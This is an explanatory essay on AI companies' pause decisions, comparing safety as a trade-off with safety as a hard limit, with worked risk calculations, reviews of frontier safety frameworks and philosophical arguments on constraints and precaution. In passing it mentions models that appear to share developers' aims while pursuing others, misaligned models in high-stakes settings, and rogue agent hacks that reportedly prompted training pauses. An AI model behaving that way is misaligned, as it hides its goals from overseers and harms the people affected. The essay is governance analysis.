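# Safety as a balance or a constraint in AI companies' decisions to pause

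## What are the two framings, and what is a pause commitment?

Governments and AI companies describe AI safety in two main ways. Some treat it as one good to weigh against others, such as economic growth or medical progress. Others treat it as a condition a company must meet before it continues development. A speech can include both framings, but a company deciding whether to stop development often has to choose between them.

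Suppose a company has trained a new model and tested whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The tests neither show that it could nor rule it out. Several developers were in this position in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

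Managers who treat safety as a balance ask whether release is worth it overall. They weigh the revenue and the benefits to customers and researchers against the chance that the model is dangerous and the harm it could then do. The unsettled test result counts as a risk of uncertain size, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Managers who treat safety as a constraint first ask whether the model meets the safety requirement. Until they can answer yes, release is not an option, and they have no reason to work out how much good it would do.

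The 2025 releases are compatible with either framing. Extra safeguards reduce the expected harm, which improves the balance, and they may also bring a model up to a required standard. So an observer cannot tell from the outcome alone how a company reasoned. The observer would also need to know the company's written rules and something about what it did when those rules became expensive to follow.

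### The framings in policy language

The balance framing treats safety as one good among several, which a decision-maker trades off against benefits such as growth or progress. For example, Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous models sets conditions for regarding the security of a model's weights as good enough. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The company may proceed if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR.

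The constraint framing treats safety as a requirement and rules out any option that fails it, whatever the option's benefits. Sixteen companies used this kind of wording at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the text in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had defined beforehand.

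A precondition is a constraint that bars a company from taking a step until it has shown that it meets a requirement. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarizes one of these as a promise to "ensure their products are safe before public release". The step here is public release, so a company could comply with the wording while training a dangerous model and using it internally.

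In the complement framing, safety and development support each other, so there is no trade-off between them. Governments at the Seoul summit spoke of AI governance that "facilitates AI safety, innovation and inclusivity" (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). This view has some merit, since misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But managers can't use it to decide what to do when their model is ready to sell and its tests are inconclusive.

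### What a company can stop, and when

Bengio and colleagues divide model development into six overlapping stages, from gathering data to monitoring after release. The important distinction for a pause is whether the company stops training, internal use or release.

Training has two main parts, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not. Once the model works, the company can use it internally, and people outside usually know little about that use. The last stage is release. The company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model later if it keeps the weights and offers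 access through a website, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

Stopping early guards against more risks than stopping late. Nobody can steal a model that was never trained, but if the company trains a model and doesn't release it, a thief could still copy the weights and strip out the safeguards. METR also warns, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that developers can detect and address some risks only during training, such as a model that appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. However, the earlier a company stops, the less it knows about what the model will be able to do.

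Companies paused at several of these points in 2026, and the word "pause" covered all of them. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August. Anthropic had temporarily halted reinforcement learning by early September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. Two journalists wrote about the essay on the same day but reported different pauses. Ortutay (2026) reported a delay to training in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Eadicicco (2026) reported a pause in general release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

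### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Companies make most of their written promises to pause in frontier safety frameworks, the policies they publish for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with such a framework.

The basic unit of these documents is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if those protections are not ready. The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" part lists the safeguards, which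 include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and guarding its weights against theft.

The Carnegie Endowment paper uses chemical and biological weapons as its worked example. A model reaches the threshold if it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and may keep it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor even store it. In practice this probably means pausing further development when the warning signs appear, because a company that waits until the threshold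 has passed will already have a model it is not supposed to keep.

The decisive test of whether a model has crossed the threshold would be to give it to novices and see whether they succeed in building and releasing a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators mostly set easier tasks instead, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it, which is why a company may say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. One remedy is a buffer, which makes safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the threshold is near, rather than when the model has clearly crossed it. Bengio and colleagues describe how several developers took a similar approach in 2025 by applying heightened safeguards as a precaution.

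Even with a buffer, some doubt remains. The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has the dangerous ability, so a demand for certainty would forbid every model. Any usable constraint therefore tolerates some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards. Deciding how much to tolerate involves weighing, and the paper assumes, for the sake of its example, a version of the commitment whose benefits exceed its costs. Under the constraint framing, the company makes these trade-offs when it draws the line, and managers are not supposed to reopen them later when considering a particular product and its revenue.

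Some companies set their risk limits in terms of marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects, in its assessment of OpenAI's framework, that this makes the tolerated residual risk depend on other companies. If a rival releases a more dangerous model, the limit rises.

### Six parts of a pause commitment

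A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model under specified conditions. These promises differ considerably in how tightly they would bind a company, and six questions help distinguish them. The company wordings in the list come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and were current in December 2025. Some companies have since revised theirs.

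- What does the company stop? Meta withholds release when a model reaches its "high" risk level and stops development when a model reaches its "critical" level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Of the twelve frameworks, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.
- What triggers the stop? xAI requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test before deployment. Anyone with the results could check that. Microsoft's trigger is a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", which covers far more but rests on the company's judgement.
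- Who decides? At OpenAI an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the ability to recommend a stop is not control, and ask companies to name the person who can actually order one.
- What ends the pause? Microsoft promises to wait until mitigation practices catch up with the risk. A pause that runs for a fixed number of weeks can end with the problem unsolved.
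- Which exceptions apply? The most important is the competitor clause, which makes a company's safeguards or pauses depend on what its rivals do. In the sample wording of the Carnegie Endowment paper, a company may drop its commitments if someone who does not follow them is close to building more capable models. A marginal-risk standard can have a similar effect without looking like an exception.
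- Who can enforce it? The answer might be a regulator, a court, an outside auditor, the company's board or nobody. Most pause commitments are voluntary, although the EU's AI Act has begun to put law behind some related duties. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

A weak answer to one question can undo strong answers to the others. A promise to halt all development means little if the trigger is an unacceptable risk and the company's chief executive alone decides which risks are unacceptable.

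### Promises to pause and actual pauses

A promise to pause is distinct from an actual pause, and either can happen without the other. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was an actual pause. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and in the quoted passage he mentions no published threshold that required it. The delay is stronger evidence that Anthropic was willing to stop for a while than that a written rule can make it stop.

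Broken promises are harder to identify. A company that has never paused may have ignored its own trigger, or may never have reached it. Promises with a deadline are easier to check. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not done so. That is a poor record on a promise that was easy to keep, though it doesn't show how the other twelve would behave if keeping a promise meant delaying a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want companies to test it under independent observation or admit that they have neither used nor tested it.

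### Finding the clause that governs the decision

Most texts mix the framings, as Amodei's essays do. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had sought a "middle way" between forgoing the benefits of AI and building it recklessly fast, which is balance language. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled thinking it a mistake to ask simply whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, because its developers can change the size of the risks. Yet in the same essay, as Ortutay reports, he gives those benefits as one reason not to halt development. He also urges governments to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is a constraint. And he writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI can be built safely, "we would stop". That also has the form of a constraint,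 but it depends on Anthropic changing its mind about AI in general, and it is hard to see which test result on a particular model would trigger it.

Counting phrases of each kind would therefore reveal little about how a company will act. A better guide is the clause that managers would have to apply if the model were finished, the likely revenue large and the tests inconclusive. Google DeepMind organises its framework around capability thresholds, which suggests a constraint, but its condition on the security of model weights gives the company three options. It can apply the recommended level of protection, judge a different level adequate (for example because it matches the protection of similar models), or judge that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The clause governing that decision therefore allows the company to weigh benefits against risks.

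## When do weighing and limits lead to different decisions?

A clause that lets a company weigh benefits against risks, like Google DeepMind's, can be stricter than one that sets a limit, depending on the numbers that managers put into each rule. An example with invented numbers shows when the two rules lead to the same decision and when they don't.

### The two rules

Suppose a company can choose among several options. Each has a benefit, B, and a probability, p, of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, the loss is L, in the same units as B.

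A manager who weighs chooses the option with the highest value of

B − pL

The term pL is the expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. The formula is a simple case of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, expected utility is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Here the company gets B with probability 1 − p and B − L with probability p, so the expected value is B − pL.

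A manager with a limit chooses the option with the highest B among those that satisfy

p ≤ r

where r is the highest probability of catastrophe that the company will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this kind of limit a risk threshold, as distinct from the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

Now suppose the company has finished a model and can release it now, delay it while adding safeguards, or stop the project.

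| Option | B | p | B − pL if L = 1,000 | B − pL if L = 2,000 | B − pL if L = 2,000 and benefits double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 100 | 2% | 80 | 60 | 160 |
| Delay | 80 | 0.5% | 75 | 70 | 150 |
| Stop | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who decides by weighing will release the model if L is 1,000 but delay it if L is 2,000. Decisions under a limit depend just as much on the number chosen. A 5% limit permits all three options, so the company releases. A 1% limit rules out release, so the company delays. A 0.1% limit also rules out delay, so the company has to stop.

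So the framing alone does not determine how strict a rule is. A manager who weighs and puts the loss at 20,000 would stop the project, while a competitor with a 5% limit would release the same model. Limits also vary in other industries. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

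The two framings can lead to different decisions when the stakes change. With L = 2,000 and a 1% limit, both managers delay. If the benefits double, perhaps because the model turns out to be much better at drug discovery, release is worth 160 and delay 150, so the manager who weighs switches to release. The manager with the limit still delays because the probability of catastrophe is still 2%.

### The price of a limit

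The shadow price, which is the benefit the company gives up per unit of risk it avoids, explains the switch. Moving from release to delay gives up 20 units of benefit and removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, or about 13 units per point. When L is 2,000, a manager who weighs will give up as much as 20 units to avoid one point, since 1% of 2,000 is 20, and so prefers delay to release. The manager doesn't move on from delay to stop, because that would give up another 80 units to remove the last half point, or 160 per point.

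A 1% limit therefore leads to the same choice as weighing for anyone willing to give up between 13 and 160 units of benefit per percentage point of risk. If the benefits double, that range becomes 27 to 320. A manager willing to give up 20 units per point would then choose differently from a manager with the limit, who gives up as much benefit as necessary to keep the risk under 1%.

A company can always imitate a limit by choosing the right L only if each further cut in risk gives up more benefit per percentage point than the last, as in the example. Suppose instead that a delay would lose the company most of its customers, so that its benefit is 20 rather than 80. Moving from release to delay then gives up 53 units of benefit per percentage point of risk removed, and moving from delay to stopping gives up only 40. A manager who accepts the first trade will accept the second as well. Whatever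 the value of L, weighing therefore leads to release or stopping, while a company with a 1% limit still delays.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this for training AI models, where developers often turn a requirement into a penalty and add it to whatever else training minimises. In convex problems, roughly those where each further improvement requires giving up more than the last, some penalty gives the same answer as the requirement. In other problems there may be no such penalty, and even where one exists, developers may have to search for it. In one experiment, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a close enough penalty took seven training runs, while a method that worked with the requirement directly took one.

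The search is necessary because a penalty sets the rate at which one thing is traded for another, but not the level that results. The same is true of L. Someone who knows only that a company uses L = 2,000 cannot tell how much risk it will accept, which was 0.5% before the benefits doubled and 2% afterwards. If the company raises its limit from 1% to 2% and releases the model, anyone who reads the policy can see the change. Lowering L from 2,000 to 1,300 also leads to release, but outsiders could mistake that change for a revised estimate. Ramirez and colleagues likewise complain that developers can relax penalties and call it routine tuning.

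Only limits that a company has actually specified have this advantage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all of them scored below 25%. Many of their thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A limit r defined this way can change without anyone noticing, just as L can.

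Many industries combine the two rules. They set an upper level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower level, below which it needs no further attention. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace this approach, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to British safety law of 1974. Suppose the upper level is 5%, the lower level is 0.1% and L is 1,000. Delay costs 20 units and reduces the expected loss by 15. Weighing alone would reject the delay, but 20 is hardly grossly disproportionate to 15, so ALARP would probably require it. The company would not have to stop, because stopping would cost another 80 units and reduce the expected loss by only 5 more.

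### Twenty releases at 1% each

So far the company has made a single decision, but companies release models repeatedly. Suppose each of twenty releases has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all twenty go well is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe even though every release met a 1% limit. After 69 such releases, at least one catastrophe is more likely than not.

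The figure assumes that the models fail independently. If they share one hidden flaw, they will tend to fail together, and the total could be not much above 1%. But earlier releases may also make later ones more dangerous. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses harm that builds up through repetition and feedback, from outputs and actions that are each acceptable. A limit on single releases would not catch this harm, because no one event clearly breaks it.

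Weighing works better for repeated decisions. If each release is worth more than its expected loss, then twenty releases are worth more than their combined expected loss, provided that benefits and losses add up. If the first catastrophe would also end all later benefits, they don't add up, and the manager has to value the series as a whole. In either case, a manager who weighs and goes ahead still accepts the 18% chance of a catastrophe in return for the benefits.

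The obvious way to fix a limit is to state what it covers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues, who give both figures, suggest that a twelve-month period might suit AI companies because it fits the business cycle. But they note that someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, in which case the harm would fall outside that period.

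Suppose the company applies its 1% limit to a whole year. If it plans twenty releases of equal risk, each can carry only about 0.05%, and even the delayed model in the worked example would exceed its share. The company could also divide the allowance unevenly, but two delayed releases at 0.5% each would use up nearly all of it, and every other model would have to wait until the next year. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes this type of budget for AI systems, dividing the total allowable risk among datasets, hardware and models and repeatedly re-estimating how much each has used. Unused budget in one part can offset an excess in another, so a system may stay within the total even when one part exceeds its share.

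### The two skiers

Philosophers have argued over the same arithmetic in debates about absolutist ethics, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. An absolutist might hold, for example, that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But courts are never quite certain of guilt, so the absolutist has to explain what to do about the doubt.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) lists three ways to apply a rule to acts that might break it. The first is to forbid any act with any chance of breaking the rule, but that forbids nearly everything, including all criminal punishment. In the worked example, it would leave stopping as the only option. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule, but almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. The third is to forbid acts whose probability of breaking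 the rule is above a threshold, which is the same as the limit p ≤ r.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the third answer with an example about two skiers. Each is heading down a slope and will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The moral theory they consider tells you to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately. Each has probability p of being innocent, independently of the other.

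Suppose you may not act if the probability of killing an innocent person exceeds 5%, and shooting either of two skiers carries an independent probability p = 4% of doing so. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the probability that you kill at least one innocent person is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 7.84%, so you may not shoot both.

The absolutist could reply that each shot counts separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you have one bullet and could kill both skiers with it. That would be a single act with a 7.84% risk, which the theory forbids. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether you may shoot. A company with a 1% risk limit per release has a similar problem. It could release two models separately if each carried a 0.8% risk, but it could not release them together in one product, because the combined risk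 would be about 1.6%.

Defenders of thresholds have tried several ways out. One is to apply the threshold to sequences of acts, as an annual budget does. Huemer objects that a court system may convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, and over millions of trials it will still almost certainly punish someone innocent. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If everyone's do, then a jury must demand stronger proof because of what other juries did. If only one's own count, then jurors on the same case may need different standards of proof, depending on the trials they have sat on before. (AI companies have a similar difficulty with their competitors' releases.)

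Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggested in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person's risk separately. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither faces too high a risk of wrongful death. Huemer objects with an imagined war in which one tactic has a 10.1% chance of killing a single innocent person. Another tactic destroys one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people. If the threshold is 10% per person, the rule forbids the first tactic and permits the second. This objection matters for AI because a catastrophe could kill many people even if each person's risk is small. Regulators in other industries commonly address this problem by setting one threshold for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people.

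A third reply is to keep weighing but cap how much benefits can count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which saving lives, however many, is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. On that theory, no number of lives saved justifies killing someone for certain, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. A crude version for the worked example would count any benefit above 100 as 100. Doubling the benefits would then no longer lead to release when L is 2,000, since release would be worth 60 and delay 90. The drawback is that once benefits reach the cap, the manager gives up any further gain to avoid the slightest additional risk.

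Thresholds also look arbitrary, since it is hard to explain why a 1% risk should be acceptable and a 1.1% risk forbidden. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts: an option should not be chosen if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. For a simple choice between an act that may break a promise and a safe alternative, the resulting threshold is 50%. That might be acceptable for promises, but a company that applied it to catastrophes could release a model with only slightly better than even odds of avoiding one. Tarsney also offers an answer to the skiers, and calls it intuitively imperfect.

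Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If the certainty of breaking a rule has a finite weight W against an act, then a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W, which is the weighing rule with W in place of L.

The argument is a bigger problem for absolutist ethics than for a company's limit. An absolutist has to claim that the threshold is a real moral boundary, so arbitrariness and dependence on the number of bullets are serious faults. A company can admit that 1% is a convention, like a speed limit, and defend it as useful. It still has to decide what counts as one release and over what period to add up the risks. Otherwise it can stay within its limit by dividing a dangerous project into enough pieces.

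### When nobody knows the probability

Both rules need an estimate of p, and nobody has a reliable one for AI catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues attribute this partly to having few incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is also divided, since companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on the latter because they are easier to test. Someone must still estimate p, but earlier, when judging which capabilities would push the risk above r.

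Suppose the company's testers can say only that the risk of release is between 0.5% and 4%, and the risk of delay between 0.1% and 0.9%. With the original benefits and L = 2,000, release is worth between 20 and 90, and delay between 62 and 78. The ranges overlap, so a manager who weighs needs a further rule. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, there is no determinate answer. On another, the manager may choose any option that is best under at least one of the possible probabilities, which permits either release or delay. A more cautious manager could compare the worst cases, 20 for release and 62 for delay, and choose delay. But even that manager would release if the benefits were large enough. At four times the original benefits, the worst case is 320 for release and 302 for delay.

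Delay meets the 1% limit because its whole range is below 1%. Release is harder to judge because 1% falls inside its range. With the same limit and the same evidence, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to show that release is safe, it delays, because it can't rule out a value above 1%. If critics have to show that release is unsafe, the company releases, because they can't rule out a value below 1%.

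A limit is incomplete until it assigns the burden of proof. Placing the burden on the company can be expensive. If the range for delay went up to 1.5%, the company would have to stop, perhaps only because its tests were crude. But it would also have a strong reason to pay for better tests, and it would have much less reason to do so if it could proceed until someone proved danger.

Managers who want to release a model will want a low risk estimate, whoever bears the burden of proof. Koessler and colleagues consider this a drawback of risk thresholds. Under a 1% limit, the company loses 20 units of benefit if the estimate is 1.1% rather than 0.9%. Weighing creates the same temptation, although they do not discuss it. With L = 2,000 and a 0.5% risk from delay, release scores better than delay once its estimated risk falls below 1.5%. A manager can also tip the result toward release by raising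 the estimated benefit, B, or lowering the estimated loss, L. The remedies Koessler and colleagues suggest include using outside assessors and splitting a risk such as a biological attack into steps so that different people estimate each one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for cyberattacks. These networks link the uncertain factors behind a risk, so new evidence about one factor changes the overall estimate.

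In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from finding that the risk was high. That conclusion would count against a company that must prove its models safe, but would make no difference to one that may go ahead until someone proves them dangerous.

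In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's own arguments still supported "very low", and that it had chosen the higher rating because it was less certain of them. A company that accepted the burden of proof would behave roughly this way. But neither rating is a number, so an outsider cannot tell whether the increase would have crossed a 1% limit.

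## What are the moral arguments for weighing safety and for treating it as a limit?

A limit sometimes rules out the option with the highest expected value, so anyone who defends a limit needs a reason to accept that loss. Philosophers have developed such reasons mainly in debates about individual rights, environmental policy and counterterrorism.

### Side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that individual rights are side constraints, meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

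1. A person can reasonably accept a cost to gain a greater benefit, for example by going to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later. The person who bears the cost also gets the benefit.
2. Society is not a person who can do the same. If you impose a cost on one person to benefit others, that person loses and the others gain, and nobody receives an overall benefit that makes up for the loss.
3. So gains to some people cannot outweigh a loss imposed on someone else.
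4. Respecting people as separate individuals therefore means not imposing such losses on them, even for a very good cause.

A utilitarian can reject the argument's first step. Perhaps it is reasonable to accept a harm whenever doing so avoids a greater one, no matter whose, and the dentist is just a case that involves only one person. Nozick has to reply that the visit makes sense because the pain you avoid is your own. Even if he is right, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. I may have no duty to sacrifice myself for others, but Nozick needs a further argument to show that they wrong me by making me do it. The encyclopedia describes his material for that argument as suggestive but not compelling. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes the related objection that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness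 of persons may show that rights have some force against the general good without showing that they always override it. Nozick himself left open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

A side constraint is different from a very heavy weight. Suppose W is about to murder three people, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. If each murder counts as −1,000, A should kill B, because one murder totals −1,000 and three total −3,000. Counting each murder as −1,000,000 doesn't change this, because both totals grow in proportion. A side constraint forbids A to kill B, because it restricts what A may do rather than giving A the goal of minimising murders. You could try to imitate the constraint by giving extra weight only to murders that A commits. But A should then still murder one person today if this were the only way to keep himself from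 murdering two tomorrow, and the constraint forbids that too.

Critics find this paradoxical, because if murder is so bad, it seems right to prevent as many murders as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses one reply, that wrongs to different people don't add up because nobody suffers the total. But then harms to different people don't add up either, so you would have no reason to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. Few defenders of constraints accept that conclusion, and the problem remains unsolved.

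Constraints on killing also give little guidance on activities that only might kill. Nozick lets people cross some of the boundaries that rights create if they fully compensate those affected. If full compensation is impossible, as when the victim would die, they need consent. Applied strictly, this consent requirement would forbid driving, since pedestrians never agreed to the risk. Side constraints therefore have the same difficulty with risk as absolutist rules, and the separateness of persons does not determine how much risk is too much.

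### Lexical priority

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave equal basic liberties lexical priority over social and economic benefits, meaning that no amount of wealth could justify giving up a basic liberty. The term refers to dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever the later letters are.

Michaelsen (2006), in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security*, applies Rawls's ranking to counterterrorism and concludes that it may rule out any trade of liberty for security. Security would fall under the second principle, along with other social goods. Rawls therefore offers a model for limiting how far governments may pursue security, and anyone who wants to rank safety first has to argue for that separately.

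One such argument is that people need security to enjoy any right. If others can kill you for speaking, your right to speak isn't worth much. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses this argument in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), drawing on Henry Shue's book *Basic Rights*. However, people exercise their rights every day without being perfectly secure. The argument therefore supports guaranteeing some minimum of security, but it doesn't show that more security always matters more than anything else.

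That distinction matters because the main objection to lexical priority is that it requires giving up any benefit for the smallest gain in safety. A transport department that ranked road safety above everything else would lower the speed limit from 30 to 29 to save a few lives, then to 28 for the same reason, and so on until traffic stopped. Journey times would never count, because there would always be some further gain in safety.

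Rawls anticipated the problem, writing that the principles ranked first must make definite demands that can be satisfied, or the later principles will never come into play. A maximum number of deaths per billion kilometres meets this condition, unlike "make the roads as safe as possible", because a department that has met the maximum can then work on journey times. The objection still has some force near the limit, since a department slightly above the maximum would have to give up any amount of convenience to get below it. Rawls treated lexical order as an approximation that holds under favourable conditions. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* is more sceptical, and calls the case that rational people would forbid every trade between liberty and other goods "much less open-and-shut" than other parts of Rawls's theory.

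### Precaution and the risks of inaction

Defenders of precaution argue from how little we know about the risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that it is unclear how to decide rationally when the stakes are high and we can't assign probabilities, or don't even know all the possible outcomes. For such cases, the strong form of the precautionary principle requires serious measures against any serious harm we can't rule out.

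Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) contains the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle. Almost every course of action, including doing nothing, might cause serious harm. A regulator who holds back a new drug until its safety is certain protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. The principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He does accept special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

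Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, which he called the core precautionary principle. It tells you to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, but only under conditions that Gardiner adapted largely from Rawls:

- You have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- You care relatively little about what you might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
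- The other options have possible outcomes that you could hardly accept.
- The outcomes you are considering are realistic.

This largely answers Sunstein, because the principle does not apply to the drug. Patients care a great deal about what the drug could do for them, and for some the worst outcome of waiting is death. But the same conditions mean that the principle covers few decisions. Even with climate change, which Gardiner considers a plausible case, the second condition is easier to accept for people in rich countries than for someone who has no electricity.

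The fourth condition also seems to conflict with the first, since calling an outcome realistic is a claim about its probability. Gardiner can reply that we may know an outcome isn't far-fetched without knowing whether its chance is 1% or 20%. *There is no core to precaution* argues more broadly that no single decision rule can capture precaution. It describes a handful of precautionary practices in navigation that together fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

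Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, keeps much of the caution but drops maximin. She argues that rational people can differ in how much importance they attach to worse outcomes, even when they agree on all the values and probabilities. For an option with two possible outcomes, her formula comes to

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where u is the value of an outcome, p is the probability of the better one, and r(p) is the weight a person gives to that probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p².

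Buchak gives the example of choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10% chance, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, and failure at either is worth 0. Music has the slightly higher expected utility, at 1 against 0.99. If the probabilities are squared, law scores higher, at 0.98 against 0.1, and success as a musician would have to be worth more than 98 for music to score higher.

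When people choose for themselves, they can be as cautious or as bold as they like, within reason. But the people who would suffer most from drastic climate change, many of whom haven't been born, are not the ones who benefit from today's emissions. Buchak argues that if you don't know someone's attitude to risk, you should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Climate policy should therefore give much more weight to the worse outcomes and accept very costly precautions, even if the risk of disaster is fairly small.

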